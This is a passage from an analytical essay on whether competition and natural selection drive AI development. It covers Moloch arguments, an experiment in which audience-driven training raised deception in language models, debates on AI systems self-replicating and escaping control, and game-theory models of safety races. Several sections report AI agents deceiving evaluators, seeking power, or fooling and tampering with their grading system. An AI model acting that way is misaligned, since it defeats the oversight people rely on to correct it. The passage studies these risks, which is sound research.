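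Cancer is an even clearer case of selection, because cells don't make choices. A cell that puts its resources into copying itself leaves more descendants than its neighbors until the body dies. Artir objects that this is not an example of Moloch, since a cell that understood it would die with the body would not become cancerous. That is a good argument against explaining cancer by incentives, but cancer occurs anyway, so selection can produce an outcome that none of the competitors would choose if they could think.

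Other examples combine incentives and selection. Alexander's factory owner would like to pay workers more but has an incentive not to, because the owner expects cheaper rivals to take the customers. Selection also operates, since owners who raise wages anyway go bankrupt. Alexander himself compares this to evolution, writing that fit companies "survive, expand, and inspire future efforts". The race between developers A and B also combines incentives and selection.

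Incentives mostly drive arms races, because governments foresee the danger of invasion and pay for armies in advance. Selection would require conquest, and Alexander notes that war had been mostly absent for the previous fifty years. Selection may have had more influence in earlier centuries, when badly defended states disappeared. It played the larger role in the spread of agriculture. Farming peoples displaced foragers who may have lived better, though a tribe that saw this coming could take up farming too.

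The remaining seven examples are easier to sort.

| Example | Mechanism | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | incentives | each player gains by defecting, and both players remain |
| Two-income families | incentives | parents take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools |
| Tax cuts to attract business | mixture | governments fear losing employers, and more compliant governments replace those that refuse |
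| Education | incentives | students seek prestigious degrees because employers look for them |
| Science | incentives | a scientist who adopts stricter methods alone gets less striking results |
| Corporate subsidies | mixture | officials want donations, and those who refuse them may lose office |
| Congress | mixture | members favor their own districts, and those who don't may lose their seats |

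Alexander instead divides the examples by how intense the competition is. In the first ten, he says, it is so intense that anyone who holds back dies out. In the last four (education, science, corporate subsidies and Congress), something such as social stigma restrains competition, and the result is permanent waste without a steady decline. But he puts the prisoner's dilemma and the dollar auction in the first group, although nobody dies out in either. Artir also asks what other value the players in those two games are supposedly sacrificing.

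### Limits on the process, and a way out

If the principle held without exception, people would already live like the rats. Alexander gives four reasons why they don't:

- **Spare resources** let people do things that don't help them compete. Alexander compares the present to the time after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when the first animals to find it feast until others arrive and multiply.
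- **Physical limits** make some cruelty unprofitable. A slave who gets no food or sleep does little work.
- **Competition sometimes rewards what people value.** A coffee grower has to please customers and attract workers. Alexander thinks this protection is fragile, because growers might use a pesticide that raised yields and made customers sick if the customers didn't know about it.
- **Coordination** changes the incentives. Laws, guilds, religions and social codes all combine an agreement with some way to enforce it.

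Spare resources offer less protection than Alexander suggests, because selection does not require scarcity. On a half-empty island, the artistic rats would survive, but a sect that bred faster because it skipped art would still become the majority.

Alexander expects technology to remove the first three limits. Machines need no sleep, and software minds that can copy themselves could use up spare resources quickly. Workers replaced by machines would no longer matter to companies as employees or, without wages to spend, as customers. That leaves coordination, but the institutions that coordinate people also compete with one another. A country that banned dangerous technology at home would still face foreign armies and companies. And if a superintelligence held most of the world's power, everyone else could lose to it even if they coordinated.

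Alexander's solution is to build a "Gardener", a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition. This would stop selection, since a single ruler would have no rivals. It would help much less with an AI race, because somebody has to build the superintelligence first, and that is what the developers are racing to do. Alexander writes that whatever emerges "might be something on our side", but nothing in the process he describes makes that likely. If careful developers fall behind, a careless one will probably build the first superintelligence.

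### Two replies

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz (2019) goes through the fourteen examples and finds most of them milder in real life. Poison does not keep getting into the coffee, people often cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and the United States has complained for years that its allies spend too little on defense. He thinks the pessimism comes from an unstated assumption of perfect competition. In economics, this means a market with many buyers and sellers, identical products, full information, and free entry and exit. Prices then fall to the cost of producing one more unit, and a firm that spends anything on other values cannot survive. In a sequel, *Perfect Competition*, he adds that even farmers' markets, a common textbook illustration, are far from this ideal.

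The sequel adds that the worst outcomes tend to destroy themselves. When people can do only what helps them right now, they stop raising children, repairing roads and defending norms, and society collapses at the next unexpected shock. A history post, *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), raises a related doubt about the rats. It argues that the human population has grown more or less continuously since farming began, without stalling at a limit, so the "Malthusian long run is so long that it almost doesn't matter".

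These are good reasons to doubt that competition soon consumes everything. They are weaker against the selection account, because selection requires only a difference in growth. Suppose careless companies have a tenth of a market and grow 20 percent faster each year than careful ones. They will have half of it in about twelve years, even if the careful companies are profitable throughout. Imperfect competition doesn't reverse this trend, but it gives the careful companies time, which they may use to get a law passed or to find a cheaper way to be safe. Some of the good news on Mowshowitz's list also comes from coordination, which Alexander himself counted as a limit. For example, the coffee is safe partly because of food inspectors.

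Mowshowitz also describes a market harsher than perfect competition. Too many companies enter it hoping to dominate later, and they cannot easily leave. His examples are ride-hailing and, at times, airlines. Frontier AI is far from perfect competition, because it has few developers and their products differ. But developers that accept losses now in the hope of dominating later could end up in this harsher market.

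Artir replies that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 percent selfish, and that much of the problem disappears if they are only 95 percent selfish. He answers Alexander's line "Business practices are set by Moloch" with "they are set by people". He cites research in which actual prisoners often cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. He also cites the 2000 merger of PayPal and its rival X.com, which followed a period in which many PayPal employees worked 100-hour weeks to beat X.com.

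Artir's solution to the fish farm problem is a contract that takes effect only if all thousand farmers sign. If anyone refuses, everyone pollutes and earns nothing. If all sign, each farmer earns $700 a month. A court then fines anyone who switches off their filter until they turn it back on. One farmer could still demand payment for signing, and Artir leaves that to the courts and to rules about who owns the lake. Because this solution relies on a court, it is close to what Alexander meant by coordination. Rival governments have no comparable court to enforce an agreement on AI.

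A little unselfishness can change the choices in an incentive case, but in a selection case it helps only if unselfish competitors can survive. Artir responds separately to the selection case by arguing that markets are not much like evolution, because people can see a shortage or an asteroid coming and prepare for it. He adds that companies can all learn from one another. That is true, but a company can learn to shorten its tests as easily as to lengthen them.

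Both critics make an exception for very advanced AI. Mowshowitz writes that "Saying 'not today' won't cut it against an AGI", and Artir leaves the problem of a hostile superintelligence unsolved. Their optimism therefore applies to the period when people still run the companies and write the rules.

### Language models that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested the trade that Alexander describes on two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two drafts, and 20 simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning draft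 and discarded the other. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both drafts.

They then set the trained models against the untrained originals on new items, and used another model, GPT-4o, to look for deception. These are the results with text feedback:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Texts flagged as deceptive, before and after |
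|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows, usually from a low base. The largest figure in the paper's abstract, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes under one training method with Qwen's increase in disinformation under the other. El and Zou also found more populist language in both models' speeches and more encouragement of dangerous behavior in both models' posts.

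The disinformation test flagged any number or quantitative claim missing from the source, whether or not it was harmful or even false. One flagged post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. The sales test looked for unfair or deceptive business practices, and one trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention silicone. A manual check of 100 texts mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but GPT-4o missed several cases of dangerous encouragement.

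The results also depend on the audience. The first simulated audience had short biographies, some taken from film characters. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 percent on average and populism by 19 percent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous behavior fell slightly. In a separate test, human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent. The gain in persuasiveness therefore also held with people, but the test did not measure whether they would punish a seller they caught lying.

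This experiment works by selection among ways of writing. Drafts vary, the audience decides which ones survive, and training makes later drafts resemble the winners. The model does not need to want sales or work out that a false claim would help. Text feedback comes a little closer to the incentive account, because a model that has learned to predict an audience's thoughts could use those predictions when it writes. But El and Zou compared rates of deception before and after training, so audiences may have liked livelier drafts that happened to contain invented details.

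The experiment did not reproduce a market. Both drafts came from the same model, no company lost customers, and no honest seller went out of business. The selection was more like dog breeding than competition among rats on an island, and a breeder can choose by different criteria. El and Zou suggest checking for bad behavior during training, but warn that no set of checks will catch everything. OpenAI's fine-tuning service blocked their attempt to train a model on election material but had no similar block for sales or social media. Whether developers would keep such checks if their rivals dropped them depends on incentives and survival in a market, which the experiment did not test.

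### What the metaphor adds and hides

Alexander's metaphor helps people recognize the same pattern in lakes, laboratories and parliaments, and it explains how a result that everyone dislikes can last without a villain. But it gives one name to both coordination failure and natural selection, which can lead to different results, as they do when a filter costs 50 cents. It also makes the outcome look inevitable, although how much competitors sacrifice depends on how fast the careless ones grow and what their audience rewards. Llama's social media posts, for example, won more contests after training and contained less disinformation.

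The metaphor can also suggest that no one is responsible. One reader of Alexander's essay concluded that much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one". But when the head of an AI company shortens a test under pressure, that is still their decision, and they can still support a rule requiring every rival to run longer tests too.

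## What natural selection could mean in an AI race

People who say that natural selection drives the AI race may mean selection among AI systems, among developers, or among practices such as skipping a test. Biologists call the thing whose variants spread or vanish the unit of selection. Lewontin's conditions can hold for any of these units, but selection is much faster for some than for others, and selection does not always involve a race.

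| | AI systems | Developers | Practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | models, agents and their instructions | habits, staff and priorities | ways of doing one job, such as a 4-week or a 12-week test |
| How variants carry over | people or AI systems copy, retrain or imitate earlier systems | a company keeps its habits, or former staff take them to a new company | developers keep a practice or copy a rival's |
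| Fitness | how many copies run, or how much computing power they get | growth, survival and successor companies | how many releases use the practice |
| Competitors | thousands or more | about a dozen at the frontier | a handful of variants, spread over every release |
| Length of a generation | minutes to months | years | weeks or months |
| Possible strength of selection | high | low | moderate |

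### Three units of selection

AI systems are the best candidates for selection because a developer can run thousands of variants at once, copy the best almost perfectly and start the next round within minutes. The variants may differ only in their written instructions, like the prompts in the experiment *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). But this kind of selection does not require a race, since a developer with no rivals could train a thousand versions of a model, keep the ten that pleased its testers most and build the next thousand from those.

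Selection among developers requires rivals, and there are few of them. They last for years, and companies founded by their former employees may not resemble them. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI wanting to put more weight on safety. Luck also matters more in a small population. If three of twelve developers test carefully and one of those three closes after losing its main investor in a lawsuit unrelated to testing, a third of the careful developers are gone.

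An equation by the geneticist George Price shows how strong selection is. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it for populations of organisms, but it works for companies too. It splits the change in the average of a trait into two parts:

change in average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change from parent to offspring

The covariance is the part due to selection. It is large only if the trait varies a lot and the variants grow at very different rates.

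Suppose there are ten developers of equal size. Five test their models for 12 weeks and grow by 20 percent in a year, while five test for 4 weeks and grow by 50 percent. The average test, weighted by developer size, shrinks from 8 weeks to about 7.6 because the fast testers now make up more of the industry. Even with this large gap in growth, a year of selection among developers shortens the average test by only three days. If two of the slow testers switch to 4 weeks at the end of the year, the average falls by another ten days.

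Those ten days count as change within companies, the second part of the equation, if the unit of selection is the developer. They may count as selection if the unit is the practice. If the two developers copied the 4-week test from rivals that were growing, the practice reproduced twice. If they worked out for themselves that shorter tests would benefit them, the incentive account explains the switch. The same figures can therefore show weak selection among developers and strong selection among practices, depending on why the developers switched.

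A practice can spread through an industry in months without any company failing, but only if other companies can see it. Rivals can easily tell that a developer has released two models in the time they took to release one, but they won't know that it quietly dropped a safety check unless an employee changes jobs or talks to the press. Selection should therefore act more readily on release schedules than on the private shortcuts that make them possible.

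### Competition among the users of AI

The best-known argument that natural selection will shape AI is about AI systems, but it begins with competition among the organisations that use them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Companies and armed forces have rivals, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are becoming cheaper and more reliable than people. Organisations that refuse to use agents lose to those that do.
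2. Checking an agent's work takes time. After months without a mistake, managers drop the checks and give the agent broader goals, access to bank accounts and perhaps the power to hire and fire.
3. Agents with looser rules have more options. An agent told only to avoid getting caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can do, and more.
4. Organisations copy the agents that get the best results. Over many generations, agents come to deceive people and seek power, even if nobody wanted them to.

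Hendrycks calls these traits "selfish" because they help an AI system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to.

The argument combines several mechanisms. Managers who drop checks to keep up with rivals are responding to incentives. Selection among organisations occurs if those without AI agents go out of business. Of these mechanisms, only the spread of the best-performing agents is selection among AI systems. A reader could accept that competition makes managers careless and still doubt that it will produce AI systems that seek power.

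Hendrycks relies on the history of AI to argue that competition is already eroding safety. IBM's Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems learned from data or from playing against themselves. They could do far more, but even their developers could not fully explain how they worked. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that careful developers shrank while careless ones grew. A developer without rivals might also have made the same choice.

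The economist Tyler Cowen thought Hendrycks's argument was too informal for such an extreme conclusion. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked for an actual model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics. He said it should assume that people will, at least in the early days, reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. It should also assume that people can manage AI systems as employers manage staff, through contracts that reward good work. If the systems did no useful work, people might stop investing in them. Cowen would not want a ruthless assistant himself and doubts that everyone else would.

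Cowen's assumptions give reason to doubt that ruthless AI systems will spread, but they are less reassuring about a race between developers. Customers can tell within minutes whether an assistant is pleasant and useful, but they can't tell whether its developer tested it for three weeks or three months, so a less-tested assistant can please them just as well.

### Developers as breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Wolves and dogs both evolved under these conditions, with opposite results. In the wild, animals that look after themselves usually leave more offspring, whereas dog breeders have often chosen meek and obedient animals and killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding.

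On this view, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which of them to develop, release and copy. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing against other models in the wild. Developers can also foresee some of the effects of a change, redesign a system all at once and borrow ideas from rivals. Boudry and Friederich argue that this makes AI development less like textbook natural selection, in which small, undirected changes accumulate along separate family lines. Even ruthless market competition need not favor selfish systems if customers, regulators and courts reward safe ones. The two philosophers cite aviation and nuclear power as industries that became safer under competition.

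They add that whether a domesticated animal or AI system is safe depends on what its breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. In an appendix, he argues that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is of little use here, because the people in charge mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. Imagine a town with twelve kennels whose customers all want fierce guard dogs. Some owners would rather breed gentle dogs, but those who do lose their customers and close. After ten years, every kennel sells fierce dogs. Although the owners chose which dogs to breed with foresight, the market determined which owners stayed in business.

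Both arguments can therefore be right about different units. Boudry and Friederich show that selection among AI systems does not automatically produce selfish ones, because the result depends on which traits developers select for. They do not show that developers in a race will be able to select for the right traits. Their argument is also about the character of AI systems, while the usual worry about a race is that developers cut corners. A developer could produce perfectly obedient models and still release them after three weeks of testing, with a dangerous flaw that nobody had time to find.

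Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they began to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for computing power and money. Such systems would have gone feral, like a cat that escapes and chooses its own mates. A rogue actor might arrange this deliberately, or someone might release them by accident. Even then, the two philosophers think very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

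### The exchange of 2026

Researchers have disagreed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about how close AI is to evolving outside human control. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned there that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution might soon emerge from current research. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment and selection arises without human direction. Experiments with simple self-copying programs in such ecosystems have reliably produced cheats and parasites.

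The paper also questions the comparison with dogs. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred animals for traits that left them as controllable as before, or more so. AI developers select for intelligence, which may help a system deceive people and escape. Imperfect control makes this worse because the systems that evade it are the ones that reproduce, just as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

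Boudry answered in a long post and condensed it into a letter that PNAS published in July. The post, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes several of the paper's objections, two of which concern the race between developers. One is that nobody has central control over published models that anyone can download and modify. Boudry replies that farmers and dog owners never had central control either. Thousands of them made their own choices, and because they wanted different things, dogs evolved in many directions.

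The other objection is that "markets can select for time-to-market over safety". Boudry grants that AI systems may meet bad standards and cause harm, but he blames the people who choose the standards, as with tobacco companies that make cigarettes more addictive. This defends his claim that the selection is not blind, but it doesn't address the danger of a race, because an untested model is equally dangerous whether its developer was greedy or blind selection produced it.

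Boudry also cites an argument that AI companies are racing toward better alignment, meaning AI that behaves as people intend. New models score better on alignment tests, and developers retrain models that behave badly. If so, competition is improving one aspect of safety. But the tests measure only the behavior they bring out. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their outward behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry accepts this in a later post, *What Does AI Want?*, and answers that breeders worked that way for thousands of years. That is true, but a poisonous new potato could not spread as fast as a faulty AI model, which can have millions of copies in use within a week.

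Müller and colleagues also point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behavior, but say the behavior could lead to an ecosystem scenario. For selection to occur, the copies would still have to persist, differ and pass on their differences. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

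So the two sides agree on what would be dangerous but disagree on how near it is. Their dispute is mainly about selection among AI systems, with developers in the role of breeders. Neither side says much about whether careless developers outcompete careful ones.

### Mathematical models of AI evolution

By the end of 2026, researchers had built models of the kind that Cowen asked for. One, which Harris published in April, describes AI programs that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and that amount is the program's fitness. The descendants may be nothing like their parents, so the population moves along the branches of an endless tree of possible designs and never returns to an earlier one.

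In this model, fitness need not rise over time. A lineage's long-run success depends on how good its members are at designing successors. Suppose program A earns enough computing power for three descendants, each of which earns enough for only one. Program B earns enough for two, as does each of its descendants. A's lineage leads by three programs to two after one generation, but trails by three to four after two generations and never catches up. Fitness is certain to approach the highest reachable level only under extra assumptions, one of which is that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of copies of itself.

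Harris also considers what happens if people judge AI systems by impression. If a system can raise its fitness either by being more capable or by deceiving its evaluators, selection favors both. Objective tests would reduce the danger. In this model, humans act as a single body that hands out computing power, so developers don't race each other. In a real race, the people handing it out would also be watching their rivals, and might accept a quick impression because a thorough test would take too long.

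*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models two populations, AI systems and humans, each of which affects the other's growth. Some copies of an AI system are aligned and use part of their resources to help people. Others are self-directed and use everything to multiply. Helping leaves fewer resources for multiplying, and if everyone benefits from it equally, self-directed lineages benefit without helping. But copies of the same system can all fail together, for example when they share a flaw, and people may prefer to restore the ones that helped them. Aligned lineages then grow more slowly in normal times but may be more likely to be restored after a shared failure.

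In an invented example, self-directed copies double in number in a normal year, while aligned copies increase by 50 percent. One year in ten, a failure destroys every copy, and people restore only the aligned ones. A lineage with no aligned copies dies out in the first failure, while a fully aligned lineage grows slowly. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if 40 percent of its copies are aligned. If people restored both kinds equally, a lineage with no aligned copies would grow fastest.

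The insurance is therefore worth having only while people can tell the two kinds apart and AI systems need people to restore them. Lo and Zhao find that selection can remove both conditions. AI systems may learn to restore themselves, and people may leave the effort of telling good systems from bad ones to others. Very strong penalties can also backfire when evaluation is imperfect, because appearing aligned or evading control can then benefit an AI system more than being aligned. Lo and Zhao mention a test at OpenAI in 2026 in which much of the activity of about 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The competitors in this model are again lineages of AI systems rather than companies.

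A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares how fast a population adjusts to a changed environment under three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behavior they inherit, so the population improves only as the best-adapted lineages outgrow the rest. This can take arbitrarily long if the best behavior is rare at first. In the earlier example of careless companies outgrowing careful ones, the careless companies would take about 25 years to reach half the market if they started with 1% of it, compared with about 12 years if they started with 10%. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals produce several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, Lamarckian evolution is faster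 than Darwinian evolution, and agent-directed evolution is faster still.

This paper's distinctions fit companies well, though it does not model a race between developers either. A developer can learn from one release that customers don't punish brief testing, and do the same for the next. It can also try different testing schedules on minor products and adopt the most profitable one. An industry that learns this way could change far sooner than it would through growth and bankruptcy alone. The paper also finds that if individuals evaluate variants by the wrong standard, searching through more of them only brings the population to the wrong behavior faster. Developers that judged their schedules by revenue alone would find the most profitable amount of testing, which may be far less than is safe.

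These models partly meet Cowen's request, since human choices help determine which AI systems spread. Their results are more conditional than Hendrycks's conclusion and less reassuring than the comparison with dogs. Lo and Zhao point to separate work by Han and colleagues on races between developers.

### When an AI race is literally selection

For selection to describe a race between developers literally, several things have to be true:

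- **The differences last.** Developers that tested for longer than their rivals last year also tend to do so this year.
- **The differences matter.** Short testing has to help developers grow, survive or attract imitators. If fast testers grew only because they had richer backers, short tests merely came along with the money.
- **Success leaves successors.** Fast testers have to grow, inspire new companies or find imitators. Bankruptcies among slow testers are not enough.
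- **Copying follows results.** Developers have to take up the practices of whoever is doing well, rather than work out for themselves that shorter tests will pay.
- **There are enough trials to outweigh luck.** Twelve developers that each release a model every three months decide 48 times a year how long to test. In the same year, perhaps one of them fails or gives up.

The last condition makes practices the most plausible unit of selection in an AI race. Showing selection among developers would require much longer records, because a few bankruptcies could easily be bad luck.

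*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter to PNAS, proposes a test for selection among AI systems themselves. The test checks whether a system in use has five properties: it can start new copies on its own; its instructions, memories or code persist from one copy to the next; something changes them, such as retraining or self-modification; rewards, benchmarks or the market favor some versions over others; and the system can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers. A system with all five could evolve even if its developer had no rivals.

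## One race computed as a game, computed as selection, and played by people

Selection most plausibly acts on developers' practices through copying. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race between safe and unsafe developers and work out which kind spreads when developers imitate successful rivals. Their payoff table also shows what the same developers would do if they chose strategically, so copying and strategic choice can be compared directly.

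### The race and its payoffs

Two developers compete to dominate some field of AI. Reaching that point takes W rounds of work at normal speed.

- A safe developer follows safety precautions in every round, pays a cost c for them and moves at normal speed.
- An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds.
- In each round, the two share a market income b in proportion to their speeds.
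- Whoever finishes first wins a prize B. If both finish together, they split it.
- An unsafe developer has a disaster with probability p and then loses everything it has earned.

In the paper's main example of a short race, s is 1.5, W is 100, B is 10,000, b is 4 and c is 1. The prize is worth 100 for each round of safe work, while the market brings in at most 4. The market income is so small by comparison that it can be left out of the calculation.

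Han and colleagues measure success by the average payoff per round. Two safe developers split B after W rounds, so each gets half of B/W. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins all of B in W/s rounds, which is s times B/W, and keeps it with probability 1 − p. Two unsafe developers each get half of that. A safe developer facing an unsafe one wins no prize. In units of B/W, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
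|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer gets** | 1/2 | about 0 |
| **Unsafe developer gets** | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Speed lets an unsafe developer win the prize, and win it after 67 rounds instead of 100, which leaves the developer free to start on something else. Because they finish sooner, two unsafe developers would do better than two safe ones if disasters never happened, even though each pair splits a prize of the same size.

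### What developers would choose

Let k = (1 − p)s be the payoff to an unsafe developer whose rival is safe. If both developers are unsafe, each gets k/2. Two comparisons determine which game the developers are playing.

Both developers do better in a safe race than in an unsafe one if 1/2 is more than k/2, that is, if k is below 1. This is true when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 for s = 1.5.

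A safe developer whose rival is also safe has no reason to switch if 1/2 is at least k, which is true when p is at least 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. A race in which both developers are safe is then a Nash equilibrium. This threshold follows from Han and colleagues' payoff matrix, but they do not give it because they go straight from what is best for the developers as a group to what spreads by imitation.

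| Risk of disaster (p) | Both safe | Leading | Both unsafe | Trailing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | deadlock |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0 | stag hunt |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | stag hunt |

The race is a deadlock when the risk is below 0.33, a prisoner's dilemma from 0.33 to 0.67, and a stag hunt above 0.67. The developers' characters are the same in every row. A higher risk alone turns a race that both want into one that both regret, and then into one that they could avoid if they trusted each other.

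Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in every row, because a developer that switched to safe development alone would lose the prize and get almost nothing. Even when the risk of disaster is 90 percent, it does better by racing, which leaves it a 10 percent chance of keeping half the prize.

These comparisons count only the developers' payoffs. Han and colleagues call the region below 0.33 the "innovation zone" and warn that regulation there would lower social welfare, by which they mean the developers' average payoff. At p = 0.2, each unsafe developer has a one in five chance of a disaster. Whether that is good for society depends on who else the disaster hurts, which the model leaves out.

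### What would spread by imitation

For the second calculation, Han and colleagues consider a population of 100 developers that race each other in pairs. From time to time one developer compares its average payoff with that of another, chosen at random, and may copy the other's way of working. The probability that it does so is

1 / (1 + e^(−β × the other's lead in payoff))

The number β, called the intensity of selection, sets how much payoffs affect copying. If β is 0, the developer copies half the time regardless of payoffs. It copies 73 percent of the time if β times the lead is 1, and more than 99 percent of the time if that product is 5. A developer sometimes copies a rival that is doing worse, and occasionally switches at random without copying anyone.

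It is easiest to follow the process first in a very large population without random switches. Let x be the share of developers that are safe. A safe developer meets a safe rival with probability x and gets 1/2, and otherwise gets nothing, so its average payoff is x/2. An unsafe developer gets k with probability x and k/2 the rest of the time, which comes to k(1 + x)/2. A standard equation for this situation, the replicator equation, makes each strategy's share grow in proportion to the gap between its own payoff and the population's average. Here it takes the form

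rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × [x/2 − k(1 + x)/2]

The share of safe developers grows when the bracket is positive. That requires x to be more than k(1 + x), or, after collecting the terms in x,

x > k/(1 − k)

At p = 0.7, k is 0.3 times 1.5, or 0.45, and k/(1 − k) is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. Safety therefore spreads only if about 82 percent of developers are already safe. At p = 0.9, k is 0.15 and the required share is only about 18 percent. At p = 0.67, the required share reaches 100 percent, so at any lower risk safety cannot spread, however many developers start out safe.

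Random switches keep either state from being permanent. In a population where everyone is safe, enough developers eventually switch by accident or copy a lucky rival to push the share of safe developers below the threshold. An unsafe population can tip the other way. Over a long period, the population spends most of its time in whichever state is harder to leave.

We can find which state that is by comparing how the two strategies do against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The one that does better is called "risk-dominant", and imitation favors it in a large population with rare random switches. Safety is risk-dominant if 1/2 + 0 is more than k + k/2, which means k must be below one third and p above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, p must be above about 0.78. At that threshold, safety spreads if more than half of developers are safe.

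A switch in one direction can be thousands of times more likely to spread to the whole population than a switch in the other. Suppose p = 0.7 and β = 1, with payoffs in units of B/W. This β is a tenth of the selection strength in the paper's example. By the paper's formula, one developer that turns unsafe among 99 safe ones converts the whole population a little under 2 percent of the time, while one that turns safe among 99 unsafe ones does so about twice in a million times. If accidental switches are equally common in both directions, the population is unsafe more than 99.9 percent of the time.

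### Stable states and Nash equilibria

Above p = 0.67, both calculations give the same two possible resting points, all safe and all unsafe. More generally, when everyone plays a Nash equilibrium strategy, nobody can do better by switching, so there is no more successful strategy to imitate, and the population does not change under the replicator equation.

The converse needs more care, because a population in which everyone does the same thing doesn't change when there is nobody different to copy. At p = 0.5, a population of safe developers would remain safe until the first unsafe one appeared, and unsafe developers would then take over. The important test is whether a population returns to its old state after a small disturbance. According to *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli*, which uses the same mathematics, only Nash equilibria can be stable in this way under most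 of the adjustment processes that theorists use.

They are only candidates because some Nash equilibria also fail. A strategy meets a stricter condition, evolutionary stability, if it still earns more than any alternative after a small group of developers has adopted that alternative. *Why multilingual, and how to keep it*, which applies these tools to languages, gives the theorem that every equilibrium strategy is a resting point of the replicator equation, and that the population returns to this point after a small disturbance if the strategy is evolutionarily stable.

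Copycats show why the stricter condition matters. Han and colleagues include these developers, which start out safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. In a population of copycats everyone is always safe, so a developer that is unconditionally safe does as well as the copycats. Unconditionally safe developers can then become more common by chance, because imitation doesn't select against them. Everyone still acts safely, but fewer developers would now respond to an unsafe rival.

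The two accounts share a list of possible outcomes but can differ on which one will occur. At p = 0.7, all-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria, and the definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which one players will reach. Under imitation, the outcome depends on where the population starts if no one switches strategy at random. With random switches, the population settles in the long run on the risk-dominant strategy.

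### Where the accounts part

Between p = 0.67 and p = 0.78, two developers that trust each other can stay safe indefinitely, while a population of imitators gradually becomes unsafe. As with the fish farmers and the 50-cent filter, those who calculate consider whether a change would raise their own earnings, while imitators look at who is earning more than they are.

The answers can conflict, most easily when there are few developers. Suppose ten developers each race the nine others at p = 0.7. If all are safe, each collects nine payoffs of 0.5, or 4.5. If one turns unsafe, it collects nine payoffs of 0.45, or 4.05, which is less than it got by being safe. But each safe developer now wins nothing against the unsafe one and collects only eight payoffs of 0.5, or 4.0, so the unsafe developer has the highest total of the ten.

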